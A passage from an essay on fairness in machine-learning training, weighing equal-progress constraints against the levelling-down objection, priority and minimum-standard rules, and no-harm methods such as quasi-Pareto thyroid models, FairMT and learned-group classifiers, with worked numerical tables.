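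Without estimated floors for adults and children, Li and colleagues' results cannot show whether FERI held either group back in this way.

### Two arguments for equal progress

Li and colleagues treat equal speed as a route to balanced performance. One could also claim that unequal progress is unfair in itself, whatever model comes out at the end. That intrinsic argument would go as follows:

1. A training procedure is unfair if it improves predictions faster for one group than for another.
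2. Average-loss training often does this.
3. Average-loss training is therefore often unfair, and developers have a reason to equalise progress even if nobody gets better predictions as a result.

The practical argument needs different premises:

1. Developers should not give any group a needlessly poor model.
2. Groups that improve slowly in training tend to end up with poor predictions.
3. Equalising progress improves those predictions at an acceptable cost to other groups.
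4. Developers should therefore equalise progress.

The weak point of the intrinsic argument is its first premise. In *Equality or priority*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1991) distinguishes telic egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, from deontic egalitarians, who think it is unjust. The telic view gives the premise little support because it concerns how well off people are. A loss curve that falls faster for children than for adults does not yet make any child better off than any adult.

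A deontic egalitarian might instead object that the developer shows too little concern for a group by letting it lag. But a teacher can care equally about two pupils without making the quicker one wait. By holding A back, the developer would deny it an improvement that would not make B worse off, which is hard to describe as equal concern for A.

The practical argument is more plausible, but it depends on facts that vary from case to case. Its second premise fails in Jain and colleagues' linear model, where the group that learned faster at first could finish with the higher loss. FERI's smaller fairness gaps are some evidence for the third premise, although the experiment did not isolate the effect of equalising rates. Once B is at its floor, the third premise is false, and a developer who accepts only the practical argument has no reason to keep equalising rates.

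### Who is affected by a training path

Most of the models produced during training never make predictions about real patients. If training runs to the end and the developer releases only the final model, any two training paths that produce that model affect patients in the same way.

The path matters more when training stops early. Suppose that with equal weights, each step removes 1% of A's excess loss and 0.2% of B's, and that each percentage is proportional to the group's weight.

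| Training | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, equal weights | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 100 steps, equal relative progress | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2,000 steps, equal weights | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 steps, equal relative progress | 0.55 | 0.55 |

After 100 steps, equal progress has helped B by about 0.02 and set A back by about 0.20. That is a poor trade by most standards, but someone who thought B's patients had a much stronger claim might accept it. After 2,000 steps, equal progress has helped B by almost nothing and set A back by 0.25.

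The best reason to care about how fast each group improves during training is that a model may be released in stages. If a company releases a new version every 100 steps, a group whose predictions improve slowly has to use poor ones for longer, and some of its patients may never benefit from the later versions. But only the released versions affect anyone, so the company could test each one on every group before release, without controlling the steps in between.

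A team that watches only the average loss may also stop training once the average looks good, even though one group is still improving. Requiring equal progress would guard against this, but so would plotting each group's validation loss.

### The levelling-down objection

The objection to holding A at 0.55 also appears outside machine learning. In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin credits Parfit with naming it the Levelling Down Objection, but notes that critics of egalitarianism had long relied on the idea. The objection is that if equality is good in itself, a world where everyone is equally badly off is in one respect better than a world where some people are better off, which most people find hard to accept.

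Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, repeat an example in which ten people each need five units of food to survive, but there are only forty units. If the food were split equally, each person would get four units and all ten would die, whereas an unequal division could save eight.

Parfit offered the Priority View as an alternative. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but it does not treat inequality as bad in itself. On this view, an improvement for B counts for more than the same improvement for A, but when B cannot improve, a further improvement for A is simply a gain.

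Egalitarians have several replies. Hausman (2014) points out that the principle of equality implies only that levelling down is always good in one regard, not that it is ever good all things considered. An egalitarian who also cares about welfare can therefore conclude that the harm outweighs the gain in equality. Hausman also describes a limited principle that applies only to improvements in well-being, so levelling down never comes up.

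In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that egalitarians can resist the levelling down objection without giving up or seriously revising their view. Much of the objection's force comes from the idea that an outcome cannot be better in any way unless it is better for someone, and Temkin questions principles of this kind. Someone who rejects them can consistently say that equality has value even when no one gains from it.

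These replies may well successfully defend egalitarianism, but they do little to defend a strict equal-progress constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) describes egalitarians as having a presumption in favour of equality, and a presumption can give way to other considerations. A strict constraint allows no exceptions, so it would require giving up any amount of accuracy for A to avoid even the smallest difference in rates.

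Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, write several theories of justice as formulas for comparing groups. If a lower loss is a benefit, the formulas give these verdicts on A and B:

| Rule | Hold A at 0.55 | Let A reach 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Equality between groups | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Maximin (make the worst-off group as well off as possible) | Satisfied | Satisfied |
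| Priority, with double weight on the worse-off group | Weighted loss 1.65 | Weighted loss 1.40 |
| Minimum standard, with a loss of at most 0.60 | Satisfied | Satisfied |

Only the equality rule favours holding A back. The priority rule favours letting A improve, and the other two allow it.

Hertweck and colleagues argue that no real system achieves a perfectly just distribution, so fairness should concern how departures from that ideal are spread across groups. If the ideal is the best prediction that each group's records allow, stopping both losses at 0.55 leaves B at its ideal and A 0.25 short of its own. Equal progress would then create the kind of unfairness it was meant to prevent.

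### Levelling down in fairness software

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) applies the objection to algorithms. In its example, a cancer screening system misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Flagging more Black patients whose results are uncertain catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by no longer flagging some white patients. This leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and doesn't help any Black patients.

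Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. The methods closed gaps partly by improving results for the disadvantaged group and partly by worsening them for the advantaged one. The researchers acknowledge that a drop for one group does not prove levelling down, because it may have been necessary to help the other. Readers cannot judge this from the usual reports, which give the gap between groups but not each group's result. FERI's two fairness gaps do not show each group's result either.

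#### Possible justifications

Levelling down can sometimes support an excluded group. Faced with a lawsuit to stop it from marrying same-sex couples, Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences until the courts had settled the law. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast temporary, supportive measures like this with the case of Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools after being ordered to desegregate them.

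They suggest that developers could likewise lower a model's performance for an advantaged group to put pressure on a company to improve it for others. Equal progress might work this way if holding A at 0.55 persuaded a hospital to collect the missing test for B. But they note that levelling down does not create this pressure by itself. In medicine, A's patients would be worse off while everyone waited.

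Another possible justification applies to scarce goods, where one group's advantage can directly disadvantage another. Screening one patient accurately for cancer doesn't disadvantage others, but a donated liver usually goes to only one recipient. Suppose two groups of 100 patients each need livers, and the 50 available go to the patients with the lowest predicted risk of graft failure. In both groups, half the patients have a true risk of 0.1 and half have 0.7. The model can tell them apart in group A but predicts 0.4 for everyone in group B, so all 50 livers go to group A.

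| Policy | Livers for A | Livers for B | Expected graft failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model as it is | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Make A's predictions equally uninformative | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Keep the model and reserve 25 livers for each group | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |

Here B gains from worse predictions for A, so this is not pure levelling down. But reserving livers for B gives it the same number with 7.5 fewer expected failures. If unequal accuracy leads to unfair allocation, changing the allocation rule is probably better than making the model less accurate.

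### Minimum standards

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality between groups with minimum rate constraints. Each group must reach a minimum level on some measure, such as the share of actual cancers that the model flags. Lowering a group's result never helps meet the standard, so one group's result falls only when another group's improvement requires it.

A test of the idea on the Adult income data used a separate decision threshold for each group. Enforcing demographic parity in the usual way raised the share of women with positive predictions and lowered the share of men. With a rising minimum, women's share climbed until it matched men's, and then both rose together. The rising minimum reduced accuracy more than the usual method did for the same degree of equality, because it had to change predictions the model had made with more confidence. The results come from training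 data, so they show how the constraint behaves but not how well it would work for new people.

A maximum loss of 0.60 for both A and B would ensure that B was not neglected, while leaving A free to improve. B could not meet a maximum of 0.50. That would be a good reason to collect better data or not to use the model for B, but not a reason to make A's predictions worse.

The main difficulty is choosing the standard. If it is too low, developers can meet it while leaving a lot of avoidable error in one group. If it covers only a single rate, such as the share of cancers caught, a model can meet it by flagging every patient, so developers would also need to limit false alarms.

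### Releasing a finished group

A developer who wants to keep the equal-progress constraint could apply it only to groups that can still improve. Once B's validation loss has been flat for some time, the developer would remove B from the max-min problem and let A continue. CoBa's absolute convergence score does something similar for learning tasks.

B still needs protection after its release, because further training for A may change the shared layers. At B's minimum the gradient is zero, so one small step does little damage, but steps in the same direction add up. If the curvature of B's loss is 5, moving a shared parameter by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.00025, while moving it by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.025, or 100 times as much. A limit on how far B's loss may rise above its level at release would prevent this damage from building up.

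A group's loss curve can flatten before the group reaches its floor, as happened with Chen and colleagues' face classifiers. If a developer released a patient group from the constraint at that point, the people the rule was meant to help would lose its protection. Developers can check for this by training a separate model for the group. If that model reaches a clearly lower loss on new patients, the group has stalled for a reason other than reaching its floor and should stay in the constraint.

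### No-harm rules

A no-harm rule lets developers help one group as long as no other group does worse than it would under a reference model. Recent methods try to satisfy this rule, but none fully guarantees it.

#### Thyroid scans

Yao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the fairness of AI prediction models by Quasi-Pareto improvement*, trained models to distinguish cancerous from benign thyroid nodules. They used 360,455 ultrasound images from 123,301 patients at ten Chinese hospitals. Of the cancers in the data, 95.9% were papillary, 3.3% follicular and 0.8% medullary. Models trained in the ordinary way did much worse on the two rare types and on images from the one community hospital.

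The researchers then kept the amount of data from a smaller group fixed and added more from the larger one. Performance on the smaller group rose and then fell, which suggests that its poor results were not simply due to a high minimum achievable error.

Their method starts with the ordinary model and trains it further. It weights each group by its current performance rather than its speed of improvement, and pushes the network to represent both groups in similar ways. AUROC rose by 0.213 for follicular cancer, 0.112 for medullary cancer and 0.173 for the community hospital, and did not fall for the larger groups. The gap between papillary and follicular cancer shrank from 0.273 to 0.070. If these figures come from the same runs, AUROC for papillary cancer rose by about 0.01, so the gap narrowed only because AUROC for follicular cancer rose more.

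The improvement is only "quasi-Pareto" because the method tries to keep any loss for the larger group small but does not rule it out. The study is good evidence that a large gap can close without holding anyone back, at least when the weaker group has plenty of room to improve. Yao and colleagues also report gains for smaller age, sex and racial groups on public datasets of chest X-rays and skin images.

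#### FairMT

In *FairMT*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) add a one-sided penalty to multitask training. For each task, they find the group with the highest true positive rate and penalise the other groups' lower rates. They treat false positive rates similarly, using the lowest rate as the target.

A penalty on the gap between the best group's true positive rate and another group's can push the higher rate down as well as the lower rate up. If the rates are 0.80 and 0.60, the gap is 0.20, and moving either rate to 0.70 halves it. The penalty favours raising the lower rate only if training treats the best group's rate as a fixed target, which the formula alone does not ensure.

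The overall results are still strong. On 29 attributes of celebrity faces grouped by age, FairMT was more accurate than MGDA (88.4% against 87.7%) and had a smaller equalized odds gap (3.4 percentage points against 11.4). With the faces grouped by gender, its accuracy was 88.1% against MGDA's 87.7%, and its gap was 6.4 points against 22.5. FairMT was slightly less accurate than MGDA on a few other tasks, such as online comments grouped by religion (83.8% against 84.1%).

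Hu and colleagues say that their penalty improves results for disadvantaged groups without worsening them for the others. However, their main results give accuracy for everyone combined, which cannot show that the other groups did no worse. If a group with 80% of the people lost one point of accuracy and the remaining 20% gained 7.5, overall accuracy would still rise by 0.7 points.

#### Learned groups

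*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) defines harm more explicitly. Each group has its own classifier, which must make no more errors on that group than a single classifier trained on everyone would ("rationality"), and no more than any other group's classifier would ("envy-freeness").

Their method does not use race, sex or age to form the groups. A small neural network learns to divide people up while separate classifiers learn to make the predictions. With two groups, this was more accurate than a single classifier on all five datasets tested:

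| Dataset | Single classifier | Learned groups | Share of people with no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 81.29% | 83.36% | 90.70% |
| Arrest (reoffending) | 63.84% | 65.72% | 87.05% |
| Violent (violent reoffending) | 81.35% | 81.91% | 91.74% |
| German (credit risk) | 70.72% | 74.24% | 90.64% |
| Bank (marketing) | 88.91% | 90.20% | 97.71% |

Dividing people by a sensitive attribute instead, with a separate classifier for each group, gave lower accuracy than the single classifier on every dataset. Methods such as FERI that give each demographic group its own head may also lose accuracy, although FERI's heads share most of the network and these classifiers shared nothing.

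The last column shows how far the method is from a guarantee. On the Adult data, 9.3% of people got a wrong prediction from their own group's classifier when the single classifier or the other group's would have been right. The method protects only the groups it has learned, so women or Black defendants as a whole could still do worse than before. Cai and colleagues chose their settings using the same no-harm score they report, so the score may be somewhat better than it would be on new data.

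#### Choosing the reference model

Any no-harm rule also depends on its reference model, and a poor choice can protect an advantage that a group should not have had. Suppose ordinary training gives A a loss of 0.30 and B a loss of 0.65, and another model gives them 0.31 and 0.55. If the ordinary model is the reference, a strict no-harm rule excludes the alternative because A's loss rises by 0.01, even though B's falls by 0.10. Allowing small increases in loss, as the thyroid method does, avoids this result, but someone then has to decide how much A's loss may rise for a given reduction in B's.
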